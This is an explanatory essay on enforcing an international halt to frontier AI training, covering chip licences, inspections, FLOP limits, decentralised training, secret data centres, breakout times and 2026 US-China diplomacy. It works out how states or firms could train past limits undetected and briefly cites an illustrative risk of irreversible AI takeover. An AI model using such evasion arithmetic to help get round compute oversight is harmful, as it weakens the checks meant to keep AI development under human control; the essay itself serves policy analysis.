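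A chip could also need permission to run. Under offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND studied in 2024, a regulator issues each chip a digitally signed licence. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the licence sets an expiry date and a limit on how much computing the chip may do. The chip checks the signature and tracks its own use without contacting anyone. When it reaches the date or the limit, it stops until the regulator issues a new licence.

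A smuggled chip would therefore stop working by itself, even if nobody knew where it was. But a licence can't distinguish training from inference. At half speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a monthly licence for normal inference has to allow about that much. With the same allowance, fewer than 800 chips could together complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Before renewing a licence, regulators would need other evidence of how the owner had used the chips.

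In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would use expiring licences, cap the FLOP that hardware can perform, and fix which chips can work together. They concede that some of this is not ready to use, particularly the parts that require changes to hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise lists off-switches and on-chip metering among the mechanisms still in research and development.

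Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for a gradually rising ceiling on capability, would eventually give data centres cryptographic controls that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. The chips could, for example, run on short licences that need both governments' signatures. If either refused to sign, the chips would stop when their current licences expired. Neither government would have to prove that the other was cheating to force a halt, and neither could continue alone. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander admits that the technology may not be ready in time and says that data centres could use cruder kill switches until it is.

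The same control would let either government stop the other's AI services during a trade dispute or a war. Someone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the system might do so too. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes Nvidia calling such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real and would grow as hospitals and power companies came to depend on AI.

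Nvidia made that statement after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip. Under Plan A, Beijing would have to openly accept the kind of function it objected to in that case, though it would get the same power over American data centres. Beijing would also need to be sure that the chips had no other hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture was good enough against a highly capable adversary.

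### Why inspectors come first

Scher and colleagues want on-chip controls eventually, but their plan begins with on-site inspectors. Chip owners have physical possession of the chips and may be governments with skilled engineers and years to tamper with them. Scher thinks current chips aren't secure enough to withstand that. An owner can also refuse to install new firmware, and inspectors can do little about it if they don't know where the chip is.

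Their draft therefore requires continuous checks at every declared site, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Nuclear sites already have similar checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at sites worldwide. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might think this unfair.

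If the treaty's technical staff decide that they can't check a group of chips well enough, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is computing. The halt can therefore be enforced at declared sites even with poor monitoring technology, but people might not be able to keep using existing models as promised. If inspectors couldn't tell inference from training at a large data centre, they would have to either shut down a service that millions of people use or tolerate a risk of secret training, and governments would be under great pressure to tolerate the risk.

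Better controls on the chips themselves are probably years away. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that good controls that could withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Less secure but possibly workable versions could be ready within months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they counted the two to five years from that month. Once the controls were developed, manufacturers would have to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. Scher and colleagues think this could take another one to two years if inspectors already knew where the old chips were.

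The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and enforces rules agreed by the parties. They could update the rules later. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), some of its functions might work on existing hardware, but old chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that many chips already in use can't support location checks or expiring licences either. Even with controls on new chips, inspectors would therefore still have to check tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

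### Whose privacy and freedom are at stake

Some opponents think the controls would be worse than the danger. One, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all other uses, and concluded there probably isn't one.

This critic rejects the common comparison with uranium. A government that controls uranium doesn't need to know what people do with the electricity made from it. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so controlling their use means watching the people and companies that use them. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The critic still accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers identify their customers.

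Alexander replies that Plan A's rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and submit to inspections. He compares this with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which place similar duties on manufacturers and pharmacies. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. He expects chip prices to rise by a few percent. Ordinary people could keep their phones and laptops, because Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all phones and computers in the world.

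He also argues that people already accept more intrusive surveillance with less justification. Banks monitor ordinary payments, and OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent chats months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no user data, which would give people more privacy than they have now.

The comparison with medicines is less comforting than Alexander suggests. He notes that pharmacies enter each sale of these drugs in a database that every doctor in the state can search, so the system does keep records on individual patients. He also concedes that the ban on cocaine led to police raids and street searches. The reach of chip enforcement would depend on how many people wanted to break the rules and how small the equipment was.

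Still, checking for prohibited training is much less intrusive than the critic fears. A meter on a power cable or a slower link between pods reveals nothing about what customers ask. Cankaya and colleagues' design requires the operator to store customers' conversations for later checks, but the inspectors see only hashes. Storing the conversations would, however, conflict with Plan A's rule that consumer services keep no data.

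The critic's objection is much stronger if governments also have to control inference. To stop people from using existing models for AI research or weapons, somebody has to examine what they ask the models. Scher and colleagues say that checking that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and they don't know how difficult it would be to check existing ones. Many companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but a treaty could also require them to report such requests to two governments.

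Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their system, and suggest narrow legal powers, joint international control and transparency as safeguards. They think freedom is in greater danger from a single company, perhaps backed by a government, building a superintelligence that obeys it. Even someone who agrees may worry about how the controls would change over a long halt. Alexander's reassurance about phones and laptops depends on frontier training needing far more computing power than ordinary computers have, and better algorithms would gradually narrow that gap.

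## Training in secret or spread over many sites

Meters and inspections work only at sites the inspectors know about. Someone trying to exceed the limit might train on a cluster too small to require declaration, link many such clusters over the internet, or use people's phones and home computers. A government could also build a data centre in secret.

### One cluster of sixteen chips

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' top speed, such a cluster would perform in a year:

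16 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

At that rate it would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. Nvidia's newer chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice as fast as 8-bit. If people can train good models that way, the estimate falls from two years to about one.

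Buying newer chips doesn't otherwise help much, because the threshold limits computing capacity. But the draft measures capacity as a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that works twice as fast at half the precision gets the same score. A cluster under the threshold can therefore do more operations as developers learn to train with fewer bits. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to come down to eight H100-equivalents, which would double all these times.

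Nobody has much reason to spend years secretly training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3, and anyone with 16 H100s can already download and run a better model.

The danger is greater with post-training, where the limit is 10²³ FLOP. The same cluster would reach that in six months with 16-bit arithmetic, or in ten weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Its owner, whose equipment no inspector has a right to see, could break the limit two to five times a year, starting each time from the best published model.

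### Why training over the internet is hard

The draft's rule for counting chips makes it illegal to link ten small clusters to train a model, but each cluster would look legal to anyone who visited it.

Slow connections are the main obstacle to training across many sites, because the chips in an ordinary run exchange weight changes several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for a model like DeepSeek-V3 trained over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Sending and receiving each update, at 32 bits per weight, would take eight days, so the run's roughly 235,000 updates would take 5,000 years.

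Researchers have since found ways to train models with much less communication between sites. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and all start again from the result. The researchers found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. This would cut the 5,000 years of communication to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further, to about 15 months. A later version continues training while the data are in transit.

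Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continues, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to make an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo near that scale, so the true penalty could be quite different.

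Memory is another constraint, since every site needs room for the whole model. Training commonly requires 16 bytes per weight, so 16 H100s can hold at most 80 billion weights. Some developers, notably Pluralis Research, instead split the model between sites. This becomes more practical as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data the sites exchange but quadruples the computation, so exchanging data slows training less. Pluralis has also reduced the exchanged data by a factor of up to 100, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on volunteers' machines.

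### What the public projects have achieved

Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that even it used specialised AI chips. His figure matches Epoch AI's December 2025 survey, in which the largest runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The MIRI draft would have required inspectors to approve all of these runs, but none would have exceeded its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

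The best documented training run spread over many sites is that of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The company Prime Intellect trained it on a trillion tokens of text, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so they were computing 84% of the time. Epoch estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute. This suggests that spreading the work out did little to reduce the model's capability, though it is only one comparison.

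Covenant AI was still training a larger model, with 72 billion weights, when Epoch published its survey. If that model also used a trillion tokens, the run would come to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute used in the largest runs up to 2025. Epoch estimated the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A network that sustained this speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. So at least one public project may already have had the means to exceed the MIRI limit, even though it was far from the frontier.

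Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since separate machines can generate the attempts that the model learns from. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to generate attempts. These machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights. The company did the larger INTELLECT-3 run on conventional, centralised hardware. A developer that can rent a data centre will usually prefer to train there.

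### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, mostly because it is hard to gather that many chips. It uses two comparisons to judge how many a network might attract:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had a peak speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
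- The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre able to do a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch concludes that today's networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times, but that they won't reach the frontier this decade.

Epoch's forecast assumes that the frontier keeps moving. Under a halt the frontier would stand still, and 20-fold annual growth would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. Growth would probably slow, because inspectors would be tracking new chips and the larger runs would be illegal. Even so, advocates of a halt can't take reassurance from Epoch's forecast as it stands.

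A better reason not to worry is that these networks operate in public. They recruit strangers, so inspectors could join like anyone else. A secret network would have to control all of its sites or trust everyone who ran them. A company or government could do that more easily than a group of volunteers, but it would have to buy a lot of chips, and inspectors might detect it from sales records.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this kind of training from runs that a large company spreads over several of its own data centres. Those company runs are much easier to police. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use about 800 megawatts, more than twice what xAI's Colossus in Memphis used when Epoch wrote. A company might split a run this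 way because no single place can supply enough electricity, but each of the twelve sites would still be conspicuous.

### Phones and home computers

Alexander doesn't show the calculation behind Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If people use seven billion phones and computers, 5% is 350 million devices. For these to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, each would have to perform about 170 billion operations a second. Many phones can manage a trillion or more, but only in bursts, because they overheat and run down their batteries.

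This calculation leaves out the worst difficulties, which are slow connections and small memories. According to Epoch AI, with ordinary methods a 60-megabit connection can exchange updates within ten minutes only for models of up to 600 million weights, and the largest models have more than a thousand times as many. Most phones also have too little memory to train even a model of that size. Alexander likewise points out that these limits make ordinary chips much less useful for training than their speed suggests. He thinks the Chinese government could just about enlist 5 to 10% of the world's devices, but couldn't do it secretly.

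The estimate is for a frontier model, though. A run at the MIRI limit is 500 times smaller than the largest runs of 2025, so it would take proportionally fewer devices, about a million. In theory, Folding@home at its peak could have done 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. Volunteers shouldn't be expected to train a model that quickly, because training doesn't divide into pieces that each computer can work on alone, as protein simulations do. But the number of devices is now plausible, so if consumer devices are harmless at this scale, it is because of their slow connections and small memories, which better methods might overcome.

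Plan A also says that if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might set a tradable cap on it, redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or cap only the chips without the new design. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy. He says people still wouldn't need a licence for a laptop, though they might pay a tax on it. A redesign would leave billions of older devices in use for years, and it isn't obvious how to make a chip that can run modern games but not train AI, since both rely on fast parallel arithmetic.

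### A secret government data centre

A government could avoid the problems of slow connections by putting all its chips in one building. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about four months, and the chips alone would cost around $3 billion.

Outsiders already find data centres with modest means. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026) describes how Epoch AI maps American data centres from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. A government that wanted secrecy wouldn't publish permits, but intelligence agencies have much better sensors than Epoch and can intercept messages and recruit informants. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. They also believe that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that governments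 may build some as they come to see AI as strategically important.

People might also give a site away. If 1,000 people knew what a building was for, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did so within a year. With 200 people, the chance would be 18% in the first year and 63% over five years. These numbers are only illustrative, and a frightened workforce in a police state might be much more discreet. But they show why a government would want a small staff, and why inspectors would be more likely to learn of a site the longer it operated.

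There may be little time to find and stop a secret training run, however. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, about six years after construction began, according to American officials. That was soon enough, because the reactor wasn't yet operating. A data centre can be built much faster. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips at its Memphis site in about four months. A government that built as fast and then trained for four months could finish a prohibited run within eight months of starting to build. If it already had the chips and the building when the treaty began, it would need only the four months of training.

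Satellites and informants can also raise a suspicion without confirming it or ruling it out. In the MIRI draft, other countries can then ask for a challenge inspection of the suspected site, but the Executive Council has to approve it. Taken literally, the draft would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, though the other would learn a good deal from a refusal.

### How much could stay hidden

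The most specific published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips from power use and customer records. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

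The group was still revising the supplements as late as 23 September, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that has published a guide to the scenario, so the figures Alexander gave in July may be out of date. The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic. Epoch AI's central estimate was that about 3% of the world's chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden. To reach 98.5%, inspectors would have to find at least half of those chips and nearly all the others.

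If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% of them is 600,000, enough to match the largest training runs of 2025 in 19 days. Plan A still estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to build superintelligence, because one large training run isn't enough. The covert researchers would also need computing power for experiments, and would have to make their discoveries with little outside help. In the scenario, they have about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million, and they fall further behind as everyone else keeps advancing.

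Under a halt, even a slow covert project might have the most capable model in the world within a year or two, because no one else would be making progress. Even if the project never approached superintelligence, its government could gain a military or economic advantage that the same project wouldn't give it under Plan A. A halt therefore needs better detection than Plan A does, although advocates often cite the same evidence for both. Strict limits on research under a halt would, however, leave a covert project with fewer outside discoveries to copy.

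### How the gap depends on the limit

The table shows the hardware needed for training runs of different sizes, assuming each run takes a year and the chips do 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed. The third column applies DiLoCo's measured efficiency loss to many linked clusters, which is a large extrapolation. It also doesn't account for the biggest models being too large to fit on 16 chips.

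| Size of run | H100s at one site | Linked clusters of 16 H100s | How hard the single site would be to find, going by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 8 | May be quite difficult |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 130 | Unclear |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 2,300 | Probably fairly easy |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40,000 | 17,000 | Easy |

At the MIRI limit, a determined small company could carry out a prohibited run undetected. It would need about 80 chips, worth about $2.5 million, in one room or a few linked clusters, and inspectors couldn't count on finding either. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so a run slightly above it would break the law without causing a disaster. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, 80 chips would need a thousand years to train one. Better algorithms will shrink both that margin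 and the smallest cluster that inspectors must find.

A secret government site is the most dangerous gap in a regime that monitors large data centres, because for now only such a site could cross the whole margin at once. Linked clusters are the next most dangerous, and consumer devices are far less dangerous than either. People are most likely to use a fourth gap, the post-training of published models on a few undeclared chips. How much that matters depends on how far such training can improve the models, which is the subject of premise 2.

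Governments could make evasion much harder by choosing a higher limit. Breaking Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But that limit would let any company with enough chips legally train a model with twice the FLOP of the largest runs up to 2025.

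## Which states would have to agree, and what happens if one leaves

A treaty to stop people from copying published models would need the cooperation of almost everyone who owns a computer, but one to stop them from training better models needs far fewer parties because so few can do it. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other countries that matter most are the handful that make the chips or chipmaking equipment.

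Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, which they expect to bring in nearly all other states. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions. The halt would eventually have to cover every country, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

The United States and China might be able to stop the frontier between them, but enforcing a limit as low as the MIRI team's would take police work almost everywhere. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, the 18% outside those two countries come to about 7 million, enough for many training runs as large as any up to 2025. Nearly any country could afford the 80 or so H100s needed to break the MIRI team's limit within a year.

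Many of the other countries have recently joined rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Kazakhstan has ties to both. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a halt, they could use these groups to recruit other countries. While the two governments disagree, a country that rejects one side's conditions can ask the other for chips.

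### What a partial halt would buy

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt on others, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The gap between American and Chinese developers seems to have changed little since then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Dario Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CAISI estimated a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3, but only in hacking. The gap between unreleased models could be larger. For developers outside the two countries, "a couple of years" is still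 a rough guess.

These figures measure how soon the frontier would start moving again, which can differ from how long a halt would delay superintelligence. Suppose that American developers need two more years to build it and that Chinese developers are eight months behind. If the Americans stopped, and the Chinese caught up and then continued at the old American pace, superintelligence would be delayed by eight months. If the Chinese moved at only half that pace once they were in front, the delay would be two years and eight months.

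If China took the lead, it might well advance more slowly than America would have, because it has about a seventh of America's computing power. An American slowdown would also leave China with weaker models to distil from, as AI Futures Project points out, and worse algorithms to steal. This effect would be small at first, because Chinese companies could still learn from the models American companies were already selling. It would grow once China had caught up and had nobody to copy. But Beijing might spend much more on AI if it saw a chance to take the lead.

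The AI Futures Project would tie American limits to China's actions, loosening them if China sped up and tightening them if China introduced similar rules. In an example with invented numbers, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the United States could cut this to about 40% by slowing down as much as it could while staying ahead of China. A country that slows down only as far as its lead allows may still face most of the risk, which is why the group wants an agreement even though it favours acting alone.

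Amodei's essay announced that Anthropic had taken a much smaller step, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China that he describes. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it.

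### What the nuclear treaties limited

Arms-control specialists distinguish vertical proliferation, in which states with nuclear weapons build more or better ones, from horizontal proliferation, in which more states acquire them. Advancing the AI frontier resembles vertical proliferation, and the spread of existing capabilities resembles horizontal proliferation. A halt would stop the frontier from advancing but allow much of the spread to continue.

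The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. It committed the other members never to acquire any, and the five only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Nuclear weapons have spread to new countries much more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

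The test-ban treaties are closer to a halt, because states rely on tests to develop new kinds of warhead:

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and each carried out most of its tests after signing. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.
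- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The two sides argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because nobody could measure them precisely from abroad.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never taken effect, since the United States and China, among others, haven't ratified it. Even so, by 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea had openly tested a bomb since it opened for signature.

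This record is fairly encouraging about vertical limits. Rivals who distrusted each other accepted them, and the 1996 treaty changed behaviour without legally binding anyone. But the earlier limits had many gaps, and the laboratories adapted. American weapons scientists now use supercomputers to study warheads they can no longer test. Developers under a halt would similarly look for gains that don't need a large training run.

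Kennedy had wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The talks failed because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept only two or three. The governments settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside. An AI training run produces nothing like the shock wave of an explosion, so a halt would depend much more on the kind of inspections that the Soviets refused.

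The comparison with a nuclear test ban also fails because a halt to AI training would require states to give up more. A state that stopped testing still had enough working bombs to deter an attack, and testing had never earned it any money. AI companies expect to pay for their data centres by training new models, and some officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Those officials are unlikely to believe that a halt would leave their country's security intact.

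In August 2026, the Washington Free Beacon objected to a halt on the grounds that hackers already have capable open-weight models. This objection is mostly about the spread of existing capabilities. A halt could still be useful for preventing more dangerous ones, just as a nuclear test ban could still be useful after several countries had the bomb. But a government worried mainly about hackers using existing models has little reason to want a halt.

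After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Advocates of a halt want to persuade Washington that advancing the frontier (vertical proliferation) and spreading existing capabilities (horizontal proliferation) need different policies, but Bessent treats advancing the frontier as the remedy for the spread.

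### How quickly a member could break out

The term breakout time also comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials said the 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In 2023, a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

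Under the MIRI team's agreement, chips would stay in service under inspection. A government that decided to leave could expel the inspectors and start training. The table shows how long one training run would take if the chips worked together at half their top speed. The larger run in the table uses twenty times as much computing as the largest run up to 2025, because a dangerous model might need much more than had been used by then.

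| H100-equivalents | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 months | 6 years |
| 1 million | 12 days | 8 months |
| 5 million | 2 days | 7 weeks |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, a government with a million chips could do the smaller run seven times. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China probably had about 2 million. A notice period in an AI agreement would therefore help only if inspectors kept control of the chips until it ended.

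A government that openly left the agreement would probably need more than one training run to build superintelligence, as would the secret project in Plan A. But it would be much faster than the secret project, because it could use every chip in the country and recruit without secrecy.

David Krueger wants governments to remove the danger by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A violator would then have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might take a country a decade or more and would make it much easier for others to intervene. Rebuilding would be slow partly because the knowledge of how to make an advanced chip is spread across large teams, so a state couldn't restart production by hiring a few experts.

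Governments could compensate the companies for their factories and pay more than the market price to anyone who handed in undeclared chips. Buying 40 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, the price of an H100, would cost $1.2 trillion, although newer chips provide more computing for the money. Supporters of dismantling say most people would lose little besides AI itself, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in the past decade.

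But dismantling the chips would sacrifice much of AI's usefulness. Although people could still run small models on their own computers, a hospital or software company that relied on a held model would lose it, and scientists would lose the chips they use for other work. Scher and colleagues keep the chips largely to preserve the use of existing models, and they are optimistic that good inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter breakout time. They admit that their compromise may not strike the best balance.

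Dismantling also makes any hidden chips more valuable. If one government secretly kept 100,000 H100-equivalents while everyone else destroyed theirs, nobody could respond by resuming their own training. When both powers keep their chips, either can restart within days of the other, so a government gains less by leaving first. But being able to restart so quickly would make the halt fragile, because a false report of cheating could send both back to racing within a week. The chips hoped for in Plan A would stop working unless both governments kept renewing their licences. If these chips could resist tampering, they might lengthen the breakout time without anything being destroyed.

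### What the other members could do

Scher and colleagues propose increasingly harsh responses. Members would first withhold chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the agreement. If a country was found to be working towards superintelligence anyway, they would use diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the work by "other means at their disposal". That could include sabotage and military force, though the phrase mentions neither, and Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

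Withholding chips would be a powerful threat against a small country. The country couldn't replace chips that wore out, and both superpowers would be watching it. If it had only a few thousand chips, sanctions might have years to work.

The United States or China would be much harder to stop. Each can put effective pressure on the other, as they showed in 2025. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. Both then shelved their measures. So economic pressure can make even a superpower negotiate within weeks, but a state with a million chips could have trained a prohibited model by then.

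Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would probably sabotage a rival that was about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, starting with covert cyberattacks. They argue that fear of sabotage could deter a race. For that to work, the threat has to be credible and the state making it has to know how far its rival has got. An attack can also backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme.

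If enforcement against a superpower failed, the agreement would probably end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The practical deterrent against either superpower is therefore the prospect that the other will resume training, which works only on a government that fears the race rather than expecting to win it.

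### The diplomacy of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down together, which is well short of a halt.

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. They are nearly identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, where the Chinese write "AI". Neither statement mentions a limit on training.

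Even the incident channel needs a lot of groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

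Trump has shown no interest in a halt. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more positive about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

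Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The agreement concerns military use of AI, so it would not slow the training of more capable models. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But CNA reports he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Neither government seems to have published results from the November round of the AI dialogue.

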